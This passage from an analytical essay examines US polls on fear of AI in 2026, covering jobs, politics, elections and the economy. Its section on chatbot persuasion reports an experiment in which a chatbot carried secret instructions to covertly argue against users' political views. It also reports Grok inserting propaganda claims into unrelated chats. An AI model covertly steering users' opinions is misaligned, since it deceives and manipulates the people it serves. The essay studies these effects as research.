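All five AI items ranked in the top 25, which would be unlikely if AI were no more frightening than the average item on the list. The 2026 results are good evidence that many Americans fear AI, but they can't show that more Americans fear it than before.

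### The survey's older technology questions

Chapman's researchers have asked about technology since the early waves, and some of those questions do allow comparisons over time.

Early Chapman surveys asked about AI by name. In *Fear of Autonomous Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee analyzed answers from 1,541 adults in the 2015 survey. They combined several questions about robots and AI into a single measure and found that about 26% of respondents had a heightened level of fear. Paul McClure used early Chapman data in *"You're Fired," Says the Robot* (2018) and classed 37% of respondents as "technophobes", people who feared things like robots, AI and technology they didn't understand. Technophobes were more likely than others to fear unemployment.

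These figures can't be compared with each other or with the 51.9% for AI and politics, which comes from a single question.

Chapman University dropped the questions about AI and robots in 2016. Its *America's Top Fears 2016* (2016) names "artificial intelligence" and "robots" as examples of its technology questions, but neither appears among the 79 fears on the full list. That description may be left over from 2015. The closest item was "Computers replacing people in the workforce".

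The table shows the share of respondents who feared each of the main technology items in five waves of the survey. The figures for 2022 come from Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 8* (2022).

| Item | 2016 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers replacing people in the workforce | 16.6% | 27.6% | not on list | not on list | – |
| AI replacing people in the workforce | not on list | not on list | 46.8% | 49.2% | 47.3% or less |
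| Cyberterrorism | 30.7% | 49.3% | 58.3% | 55.9% | 47.3% or less |
| Government tracking of personal data | 33.1% | 45.2% | 47.9% | 52.7% | 48.9% |
| Corporate tracking of personal data | 28.7% | 47.6% | 48.8% | 50.7% | – |
| Technology that I don't understand | 15.7% | 18.7% | 22.2% | 25.9% | – |

(A dash means that the coverage of the 2026 results gives no figure. Items outside the 2026 top ten can't have exceeded the 47.3% of the tenth item.)

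The only important wording change is in the workforce item, where "AI" replaced "computers". The other changes are trivial, such as a hyphen in "cyber-terrorism". The table leaves out seven waves, so it can't show exactly when a share changed between 2016 and 2022, or what happened in 2023.

The 2016 figures should also be read with some caution, because nearly all the major fears were much less common then. Between 2016 and 2022, fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill rose from 35.9% to 60.2%, and fear of air pollution rose from 20.7% to 47.3%. In Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears 2024* (2024), the sociologist Ed Day interprets the trend as "Americans are more afraid of everything," pointing out that only one fear was above 50% in 2015, while all of the top ten were by 2018.

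That may be right, but the change of polling firm after the 2016 wave could also have raised many of the shares at once. Fear of computers replacing workers rose from 16.6% to 27.6%, but many fears unrelated to technology rose at least as much, so the increase is weak evidence that people have become more afraid of machines in particular.

The technology fears that can be compared between 2025 and 2026 fell. Fear of government tracking fell by 3.8 points, which could be chance. Fear of cyberterrorism fell by at least 8.6 points, which is unlikely to be chance, and dropped from fourth place to outside the top ten. If fear of AI grew between the two surveys, that growth wasn't part of a general increase in fear of technology.

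### Fear of workers being replaced

The workforce item comes closest to tracking fear of AI over time in the survey. It ranked 67th of 79 items in 2016, 65th of 92 in 2022, 24th in 2024 and 17th in 2025.

#### The jump between 2022 and 2024

The share rose by 19.2 points between 2022 and 2024. The margin of error for a change between two waves is usually between 5 and 6 points, so sampling error does not explain the increase. Fears did not rise generally over the same period. Most of the other items on both lists barely changed, and the next largest increase, for illegal immigration, was 10.3 points.

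The researchers changed "computers" to "AI" in the survey's wording during the same period. Someone asked about computers in 2022 might have thought of self-checkout machines and office software, which had been around for decades. "AI" suggests something newer and more capable. The new wording could have raised the share of people who reported fear even if nobody had become more afraid.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people saw for the first time that a computer could write a passable essay or computer program, so a real rise in fear would not be surprising.

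The researchers could have separated the two effects by giving half the sample the old wording and half the new one. Both halves would have lived through the same events, so any difference between them would have come from the wording. Without such a test, the best evidence comes from pollsters who kept their wording the same.

Pew Research Center asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. Pew's wording did not change between those years, so the rise makes it likely that a good part of Chapman's jump was real too. It is impossible to say how large a part, because concern about AI in daily life is not the same as fear of AI replacing workers.

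People don't seem to have become more worried about their own unemployment. Fear of being unemployed was 43.9% in 2022 and 44.6% in 2025, while the workforce item rose from 27.6% to 49.2%. The 2024 figure for fear of being unemployed was unusually low, probably because of how the researchers counted "doesn't apply to me" answers, since fear of being unable to pay off college debt also fell that year, from 43.0% to 22.2%, before returning to 43.1%. The workforce item shows no such dip.

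#### From 2024 to 2025

The share rose again in 2025, but only by 2.4 points, an increase that chance alone could easily explain. The 2024 survey had 1,008 respondents and a margin of error of 4 points, so the margin of error for the change is about 5.4 points.

The 2024 list includes the workforce item, at 46.8%, but Chapman University's comparison of the two waves gives no 2024 value for it and marks the change as "N/A", as if the question were new in 2025. The comparison also omits the 2024 value for the collapse of the electrical grid, which was on the list too, so the omissions look like a clerical error.

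#### From 2025 to 2026

The coverage doesn't give the exact share for 2026. Since the item was outside the top ten, its share was at most 47.3%, down at least 1.9 points from 49.2%. The margin of error for a change between these two waves is about 5.2 points, so the fall would exceed it only if the 2026 share was below 44%.

It may well have been. According to Brancaccio, high medical bills ranked 18th and AI hurting the environment was just behind. He then places the workforce item in the top 25, which suggests a rank somewhere from 20th to 25th. The shares at those ranks tend to be several points lower than the share at tenth place:

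| Wave | 10th item | 20th item | 25th item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 52.5% | 47.9% | 45.9% |
| 2025 | 52.7% | 48.3% | 45.2% |
| 2026 (estimated from the gaps in 2024 and 2025) | 47.3% | about 43% | about 40% |

If the 2026 list had similar gaps, between 40% and 43% of respondents feared AI replacing people in the workforce, about 6 to 9 percentage points fewer than in 2025. Chapman's full list could prove this rough estimate wrong. Still, the only AI fear with results from earlier years seems to have become less common in 2026, the same year that AI entered the top ten.

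These figures don't show that fear of AI is falling, either. The shares for the eight older items in the top ten fell by 4.4 points on average, and the same cause, whether a change in method or a calmer public, could explain most of the apparent fall in the workforce item. That item probably dropped three to eight places in rank, but new AI items took at least three of those places, and it roughly held its position relative to the older fears.

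The new items might also have lowered the fear reported on the workforce item. In 2025 that was the only item where respondents could report a fear of AI, so a person worried mainly about fake videos of politicians might have ticked "afraid" there. In 2026 that person could report the worry under the item about politics and answer the workforce item with only jobs in mind.

### Polls that repeat their questions

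Polls with a longer record could show whether fear of AI was rising before Chapman's interviews in April 2026. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* calls comparable long-run data on opinion about AI "rare", because most surveys measure opinion only once. It highlights two recurring YouGov series, one on whether workers worry that their jobs will be automated and one on whether people think robots will ever surpass human intelligence.

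Tangermann supports his claim about a "fever pitch" with a September *Politico* poll in which roughly two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. That share is striking, but a single reading can't show whether it has risen from a year earlier.

#### Concern and excitement

Pew's question about concern and excitement has one of the longest records:

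| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase in concern happened between 2022 and 2023. Most of it seems to have come from people who had been equally concerned and excited, since that group shrank by 10 points and the mainly excited group by 5.

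The share has changed little since. In its latest survey, Pew Research Center (2026) polled 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the 2025 survey was about as precise, the margin of error for the change between the two is roughly 2.5 points, which is larger than the rise from 50% to 52%.

By Pew's measure, about half of Americans were already mainly concerned about AI in 2023, which makes it less likely that 2026 was the year they became afraid of it. If Chapman had asked its new questions in 2023, an AI fear might have entered the top ten then, although a fear needed a higher percentage to do so in those years.

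Fear could still have risen while Pew's results stayed flat, because Pew asks whether concern or excitement is stronger, not how strong either one is. Someone who was mildly uneasy in 2023 and terrified by 2026 would have chosen "more concerned than excited" both times.

#### Jobs

Americans have continued to grow more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated a question from April 2025 about whether AI would increase or decrease the number of job opportunities. Pew Research Center repeated a similar question after two years in *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago*. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) covers workers' worries about their own jobs.

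| Source | Answer | Earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | AI will decrease the number of job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | AI will lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Saad | Worried that technology could make own job obsolete (workers only) | 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) |

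Quinnipiac's 14-point rise in less than a year is the sharpest. The share expecting AI to create more jobs than it removes fell from 13% to 7%, and the share expecting little difference fell from 24% to 18%. Pew's rise is half as large over a longer period, and its question covers the next 20 years.

These results seem to conflict with Chapman's workforce item, which rose slightly in 2025 and then apparently fell. Timing can't explain the difference, since Quinnipiac finished its interviews only about a week before April began.

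One possible explanation is that people came to expect job losses without becoming more afraid of them. Quinnipiac and Pew asked people what they expected, while Chapman asked about fear, and people can get used to the idea that AI will take jobs. The Gallup result is harder to explain this way, because Gallup asked about worry, which is much closer to fear. But Gallup asked only workers, and only about their own jobs, and it published the result in September.

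The other explanation is that something in Chapman's 2026 method lowered most of its results. Adding the average fall of 4.4 points back to the estimated workforce share gives about 44% to 47%, which is closer to the 2025 figure of 49.2% but still below it. A change in method of that size would therefore hide at most a small rise, much smaller than the one Quinnipiac found.

I think the first explanation probably accounts for more of the difference, but I can't be confident without the exact 2026 share.

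#### After the spring

Some evidence suggests that attitudes worsened during 2026. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Trust had risen gradually over the previous two years, so this was a small reversal. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

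Lower trust in businesses plausibly accompanies greater fear of AI, though the two are different. The Economist/YouGov poll also found that concern about AI was rising in September 2026, five months after Chapman's interviews.

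## Fear that AI will harm politics

The third most common fear of 2026 was of AI "harming the political process", in the words that Marketplace quotes from the survey. The political process includes campaigning, voting and lawmaking, and AI could harm each of them in several ways. A respondent who ticked "afraid" might have been thinking of:

- fabricated images, video or recordings of candidates
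- chatbots that talk voters into changing their minds
- foreign governments using AI to spread propaganda
- chatbots giving wrong answers about when, where or how to vote
- AI companies using their money to influence lawmakers
- the government using AI to watch citizens

One question can't show which of these harms respondents had in mind, or whether they were thinking of anything so specific. A wrong answer about a polling place and a donation to a senator have little in common except that both involve AI, and a law against one wouldn't prevent the other.

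The phrase also fits some of the harms better than others. A faked video of a candidate clearly fits, but surveillance fits less well unless the government uses it against its opponents. Respondents who worried about surveillance could say so under a separate item on government tracking of personal data.

Except for wrong answers about voting, these are mostly cases of somebody using AI to get what they want. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, said of the university's September poll that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Many people who fear that AI will harm politics may mainly fear what politicians, companies and foreign governments will do with it.

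### Polls about particular harms

Other pollsters have asked about some of these harms separately. Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*, describes a survey of 1,568 likely voters commissioned by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), a trade group for people who work on campaigns. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) compiles the progressive polling group's results on AI companies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys in which the University of Pennsylvania center asked adults what effects they expect AI to have over the next ten years.

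| Harm | Closest question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated video | Is it acceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said? | 95% unacceptable | Greenwood |
| False information | What effect will AI have on the accuracy of news and information online? | 51% negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI companies' influence | Which industries have too much influence over US politics? (Pick up to three) | 34% chose tech and AI | Navigator Research |
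| Surveillance | What effect will AI have on personal privacy and data security? | 69% negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

These percentages don't rank the harms, because the questions are too different. Nearly everyone calls a faked video unacceptable, but many of them may not be worried about one. The figure for AI companies is low partly because people could pick only three industries. Even the most common choice, oil and gas companies, got just 40%.

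### Fabricated video and audio

The AAPC Foundation's survey is the most detailed of these on what campaigns themselves might do. The pollsters asked about each use of AI twice, with and without a notice telling voters about it:

| What the campaign uses AI for | Unacceptable without a notice | Unacceptable with a notice |
|---|---|---|
| A video of an opponent saying something they never said | 95% | 93% |
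| A voice that sounds like its own candidate | 84% | 80% |
| Fundraising emails and text messages | 51% | 46% |

Campaigns and their allies can already make convincing fakes. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November.

Documenting such a fake is much easier than measuring its effect. A researcher would need to compare turnout among people who heard the call with turnout among similar people who didn't. Even a fake that reaches millions may mostly reach people who had already made up their minds. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of the harm, though a single fake released just before a very close election could matter a great deal.

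Campaigns are using more AI. In the AAPC's *2026 Member Survey* (2026), 76% of political consultants said AI had played a significant or moderate role in campaigns over the past year, up from 52% in 2025. Greenwood reports that campaigns mostly adopt it to save time on tasks such as drafting fundraising appeals. Voters who fear deepfakes have little reason to be alarmed by such uses.

Requiring disclosure is the most popular remedy. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* reports that 73.7% of 1,000 people polled in May 2026 said campaigns should always have to disclose using AI to write, edit or generate messages. Another 18% wanted disclosure in some cases, such as when the content is misleading.

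But labels seem to reassure very few people. In the AAPC Foundation's figures, a notice lowered disapproval by only two to five points. Another AAPC Foundation study also found that an AI disclaimer reliably lowered an ad's credibility, even on ads made by traditional methods, according to the notes for an episode of the Campaign Trend Podcast.

A rule requiring a warning on every use of AI could make voters distrust honest ads as well as deceptive ones, and it would put the same warning on a faked confession and an email that AI had tidied up. A rule limited to realistic depictions of things that never happened would avoid most of these problems, but it would fall well short of what most people in Verasight's poll wanted.

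AI fakes can do harm even when nobody believes them, because once voters know that AI can imitate anyone, a politician caught on a real recording can claim it is fake.

### Persuasion by chatbots

There is much better evidence on persuasion, because researchers can assign people to conversations at random.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 text conversations with AI systems or humans. For most of the study, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader for about 15 minutes.

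The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies to argue for, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The humans and the AI each tried to persuade members of the public, without debating each other, and the researchers compared the results with those of a chat about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Average shift toward the persuader's side |
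|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 to 14 points, depending on the experiment |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a human, it did no better than the coached debaters.

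More worryingly for politics, the number of checkable claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the persuader had lied had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate, where 0 would mean no relationship.

The effect extended to behavior in a final experiment, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

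Most of the change in opinion didn't last, however. When the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

#### Persuasion in everyday use

These participants had agreed to a long conversation about politics, but most people use chatbots for other things. A company that wanted to sway those people would have to have its chatbot raise the subject, which users could easily notice. In May 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and the news spread quickly.

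Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler approach. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they divided 3,160 of these people at random into three groups for another eight weeks:

- The first group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally.
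- The second group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third group also used an ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The single open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was barely detectable and about a tenth the size of the open one.

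One reason is that the chatbot seldom made the covert arguments. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations.

But this explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert arguments had less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect, even on people who received them. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets probably persuades people only weakly.

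The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the covert method because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people had seen their last covert argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for a covert argument within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the arguments was about two fifths as large as the open conversation's. The researchers warn against reading this as a causal effect, but it suggests that some of the difference arises because the covert arguments' effect fades over time.

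#### How much could this move an election?

The answer depends on how many voters have such conversations. In the AAPC Foundation's survey, 11% of likely voters had used an AI tool for election information during the 2026 campaign. Suppose that every one of them had a conversation as persuasive as the open one about basic income, and that all the chatbots pushed in the same direction. The average shift across all voters would be

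0.11 × 21 ≈ 2.3 percentage points

which could decide a close race. If the effect then faded as much as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 0.3 points would remain some months later.

Both figures are probably far too high. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans hold firm views on it, and a voter's choice between a Democrat and a Republican is much harder to change. Rival companies would also have to push in the same direction without anyone noticing, but the covert group in the experiment rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it. Outsiders could also check for a political slant by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions.

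In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults in July and August, 64% said they had tuned out news about government and politics because of fatigue or overload.

It is therefore reasonable to fear that chatbots can persuade people in long conversations, but there is little sign so far that they can quietly influence the public. That could change if people start discussing politics with them at length. Hackenburg and colleagues' results would then be a better guide to chatbots' effect on the public than they are now.

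### Foreign influence campaigns

Foreign governments have good reasons to prefer methods that don't depend on voters seeking out a conversation. The Record's "OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT" (October 2026) covered two examples that OpenAI had made public. The company said it had banned the accounts behind both operations.

According to OpenAI, the Russian operators ran a research center in Latin America as a front, with local staff who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators used seven fake journalist identities, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

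Neither operation relied on AI alone. The Russians also had the research center and its staff, and the Iranians needed outlets to run their articles. The AI-written comments were probably the cheapest part of the work and seem to have achieved the least. AI probably makes such campaigns cheaper and their foreign authors harder to spot, but somebody still has to get people to pay attention.

The denials and the republished articles suggest that the material had some reach, but they don't show whether anyone changed their mind. The account also comes from OpenAI, which can see what people do with its own products but much less of what operators do with another company's model or one they run on their own computers. These two cases are therefore good evidence that governments use AI for propaganda, but they are of little use for estimating how much of it there is.

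### Wrong answers about voting

A chatbot can harm an election without anyone intending it. If it gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, that person may lose the chance to vote. Unlike a political argument, a wrong date can do this harm without being persuasive.

Relatively few people ask chatbots about elections. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,892 people by the polling firm Change Research, in which 15% of voters planned to get political information from chatbots. In the AAPC Foundation's October survey, 4% of likely voters had used an AI tool for election information in the past month, and 1% called such tools their most credible source. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 US conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%,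 or about 25, included a request for a voting recommendation.

Search engines reach many more voters. About 40% of likely voters in the AAPC Foundation's survey had gotten election information from an AI-written summary in their search results, and only 53% of those had realized that AI wrote it. By these figures, nearly one in five likely voters had read AI's account of the election without knowing it:

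0.40 × (1 − 0.53) ≈ 19%

Most of those summaries may well have been correct. But a mistake in one would reach people who had no particular reason to double-check it, and it could be repeated to everyone who typed a similar question, whereas a poll worker who gives out the wrong date misleads only the people who ask.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely between AI models. They studied models used for persuasion, so their figures don't measure how often a chatbot gets a polling date wrong. But participants couldn't spot false claims, which is a reason to doubt that voters would catch such an error. Election offices publish the correct answers, so companies can test their systems against them or send users to the official page.

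### AI companies' money and influence

AI companies could also harm politics by spending money to influence it. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict regulation of AI and began with more than $100 million in commitments.

Navigator Research's polls suggest that many Americans would object. In July 2026, 65% of people in battleground congressional districts had an unfavorable view of AI companies, and 23% had a favorable one. The same share, 65%, agreed that AI chief executives were "part of a corrupt elite" who profit from harmful, addictive products and use the money to manipulate politics.

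I would put less weight on this last figure. The statement combines several accusations, and a parent who thinks chatbots are addictive might agree with it without having any view on lobbying. Navigator Research also tests messages for progressives, and this statement reads like one. Its April question, which asked a national sample which industries have too much influence, is fairer. A substantial share, 34%, chose tech and AI companies, but tech companies were unpopular for other reasons long before ChatGPT, and the question doesn't separate them from AI companies.

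It is hard to show that such spending changes laws, because donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them. Still, 68% of the 1,320 adults in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's June and July survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. Only 8% said it had done too much.

This agreement between the parties is unusual. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart on AI regulation, the smallest gap of the eight. When voters of both parties want more regulation and don't get it, they can easily suspect that money is the reason, whether or not they are right.

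AI companies also have a kind of influence that oil companies lack. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build persuasive AI can decide which positions it argues for. If people come to rely on chatbots for political information, that power could eventually give the companies more influence than campaign donations do. So far, covert persuasion has had only a small effect, which suggests that donations are more practical.

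### Government surveillance

Surveillance can harm politics if people who think the government is watching them avoid protests or stop criticizing officials. AI makes surveillance cheaper because software can search through recordings and messages that no agency has enough staff to review.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, 69% of respondents expected AI to harm privacy and data security, the highest share for any of the 13 areas covered, and only 6% expected it to help. But the question also covers hackers and companies, so it is not a measure of fear of the government. Respondents were much more divided when the center asked about the effectiveness of government services earlier in the year, with 31% expecting AI to make them worse and 24% expecting it to make them better.

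Chapman's own item on government tracking of personal data is more relevant, but it doesn't mention AI. If alarm about AI surveillance had been spreading quickly, the share of respondents who fear this tracking would probably have risen in 2026, but it didn't.

### A new fear or an old distrust?

Corrupt officials are consistently the top fear in Chapman University's survey. In the 2025 findings, Steven Pfaff, a sociologist on the survey team, said this fear seems to come from a perception that money "has distorted the political process" and that powerful interests get their way at the public's expense. The researchers also used the words "political process" in their new question about AI in 2026.

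Many respondents may therefore have been expressing the same distrust in two answers. Someone who already thinks that politicians lie and that rich companies buy laws doesn't need to know much about AI to expect it to make politics worse.

The order of the AI fears supports this, because each ranked close to an older fear about the same subject. AI harming politics was two places below corrupt officials, and AI hurting the economy was two places below economic collapse. AI hurting the environment was further down, in the same part of the list as climate change. If people were reacting mainly to the technology, the AI fears should have ranked close to one another. These are only three pairs, but people's fear of AI seems to depend a good deal on how they already felt about the thing it might harm.

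Some evidence suggests that distrust of politicians does not fully explain the fear that AI will harm politics. Madata.GR reports that 46% of people who use AI at least weekly feared its effect on politics, compared with 55% of those who never use it. Distrust alone would not obviously produce this gap, although users may differ from non-users in other ways.

#### What individual answers would show

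The published percentages can't settle this, but Chapman's researchers have each respondent's answers and could test it. They could start by counting how many people feared both corrupt officials and AI harming politics. Since 61.1% feared the first and 51.9% feared the second, between 13% (61.1 + 51.9 − 100) and 51.9% must have feared both.

| If the two fears were... | Share who fear both | Share of those afraid of AI in politics who also fear corruption |
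|---|---|---|
| As separate as possible | 13.0% | 25% |
| Unrelated | 31.7% | 61% |
| As closely linked as possible | 51.9% | 100% |

A real figure well above 61% would show that the fears tend to occur in the same people. But that alone wouldn't prove that distrust of politicians causes the fear of AI, since anxious people tend to report many fears.

The researchers could address this by comparing people with the same average level of fear across the rest of the list. If, among these people, fear of corruption predicts fear of AI in politics better than fear of AI replacing workers does, the new item mostly measures existing distrust. If fear of AI replacing workers or of unfamiliar technology is the better predictor, AI itself matters more.

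Chapman's researchers have also measured distrust without mentioning fear. In 2025, they asked whether the government was concealing what it knew about "the South Dakota crash", an event they had made up, and 43% of Americans agreed that it was. If the 2026 questionnaire repeated the question, the researchers could check whether people who agreed were especially likely to fear AI's effect on politics.

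Even a strong link between distrust of politicians and fear of AI wouldn't show which came first. Distrust might make people more afraid of AI, but alarming stories about deepfakes might also make people more suspicious of politicians. To find out, researchers would need to interview the same people more than once and see whether those who distrusted politicians at the start became more afraid of AI later. Chapman's survey isn't set up for this because it uses separate samples. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did survey some people twice, with 1,241 of its summer respondents having also answered in the spring, but none of its published AI questions is about elections or corruption.

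## Fear that AI will hurt the economy

In 2026, 49.7% of respondents feared AI "hurting the economy", the item's wording according to Marketplace. This fear is easy to confuse with several others on the list, because recessions, layoffs and lost savings often happen together. The 2025 figures here come from Chapman University.

| Item | Whose loss | Cause | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic or financial collapse | The country's | Any | 58.2% | 50.6% |
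| AI hurting the economy | The country's | AI | not on list | 49.7% |
| AI replacing people in the workforce | Workers' in general | AI | 49.2% | 47.3% or less |
| Not having enough money for the future | One's own | Any | 52.4% | 47.3% or less |
| Being unemployed | One's own | Any | 44.6% | 47.3% or less |

"Collapse" means a disaster from any cause, while "hurting" covers any amount of damage, so a respondent who expects AI to raise unemployment by half a percentage point could reasonably choose "afraid". A crash caused by AI would fit both items. About the same share of respondents fear each, and fear of collapse was more common in 2025, so there is no sign that AI has added much to that older fear.

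The item on AI replacing people covers a somewhat different fear from the item on the economy. Someone might fear for office workers and still expect the economy to boom, since companies that produce more with fewer people can make a country richer while leaving many of its workers worse off.

None of the AI items in the news coverage is about the respondent's own job. "Being unemployed" comes closest, but it covers job loss from any cause, including illness and an ordinary recession.

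### Personal and society-level fear

Personal fear is fear of harm to oneself or one's family, while society-level fear is fear of harm to the country, its politics or its economy. People can have a great deal of society-level fear and still feel fairly secure themselves.

Political scientists have studied the two kinds of judgment for decades. Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet argued in *Sociotropic Politics* (1981) that Americans' votes follow their view of the national economy more closely than the state of their own finances.

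People can also be much gloomier about the country than about themselves. In *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2023* (2024), the Federal Reserve reported that 72% of adults were doing at least okay financially, but only 22% rated the national economy as good or excellent. Some of that gap is because "okay" is a lower bar than "good", but this doesn't explain why the share rating the economy good or excellent had dropped from 50% in 2019, while the share doing at least okay had only slipped from 75%.

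One likely reason is that people know their own bank balance but learn about the economy largely from the news, which covers factory closings more than factories that stay open.

A gap can also arise without anyone being wrong. If AI were going to eliminate 5% of all jobs and everybody knew it, every adult would correctly expect fewer jobs, but the average worker would have only a 1 in 20 chance of losing theirs. Quinnipiac University's March poll roughly fits this pattern: far more people expected fewer jobs than were concerned about their own. Retired people add to the gap because they have no job to lose but may well worry about their grandchildren's.

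Chapman's 2025 list has a similar gap for the climate. Global warming and climate change frightened 48.8% of respondents, and climate change where they live frightened 41.5%. But personal fears aren't always less common. More people feared not having enough money for the future than feared AI replacing workers, presumably because running short of money is an ordinary misfortune that most people can easily imagine.

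### Is the fear mainly about jobs?

Seth Benzell, an economist at Chapman who studies AI, said that fears about AI go far beyond automation and job losses to its effects on society, politics and the economy as a whole, according to a paraphrase by Madata.GR. David Brancaccio made a similar point on Marketplace when he contrasted the survey's results with the complaint that robots had taken someone's job.

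The order of the items fits Benzell's view. AI harming politics ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh, while AI replacing people at work ranked roughly 20th to 25th. If people mainly feared job losses, the item about AI replacing people at work should have ranked first among the AI items. The fear about politics is especially good evidence, since faked videos and foreign propaganda have little to do with automation.

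The economy item supports him less strongly. The share of respondents who feared AI replacing workers can only be estimated from that item's rank, at between 40% and 43%. If that estimate is right, at least 7% to 10% of adults feared for the economy without fearing the replacement of workers, or between a seventh and a fifth of those who feared for the economy. The published figures don't rule out that the rest were all thinking mainly of jobs.

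Brancaccio's contrast is harder to test, because "robots stole my job" describes a personal loss and Chapman didn't ask about that. The closest figure is from Saad's Gallup report, in which 27% of workers worry about their own jobs. That is far below 49.7%, which suggests that Brancaccio is right, although the Gallup figure leaves out everyone without a job.

### What people expect AI to do

Polls about what people expect from AI rank jobs and the economy in the opposite order. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes an April Fox News poll that asked voters whether AI helps or hurts various parts of life. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* covers the economy over the next ten years. *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"* (김, 2026), a Korean news article, reports on a September CNN/SSRS poll of 1,206 adults that included a question about their own finances.

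| Source | What people judged | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March | Will AI decrease or increase the number of job opportunities? | 70% | 7% |
| Pew Research Center, June | Will AI lead to fewer or more jobs in the US over the next 20 years? | 71% | 5% |
| Balara, April | Does AI hurt or help US job creation? | 56% | 21% |
| Balara, April | Does AI hurt or help the national economy? | 42% | 27% |
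| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | What impact will AI have on the overall US economy in the next 10 years? | 38% | 19% |
| 김, September | What effect will AI have on your own finances? | 48% | 18% |

(The questions are paraphrases. Fox News polled voters and the others polled adults.)

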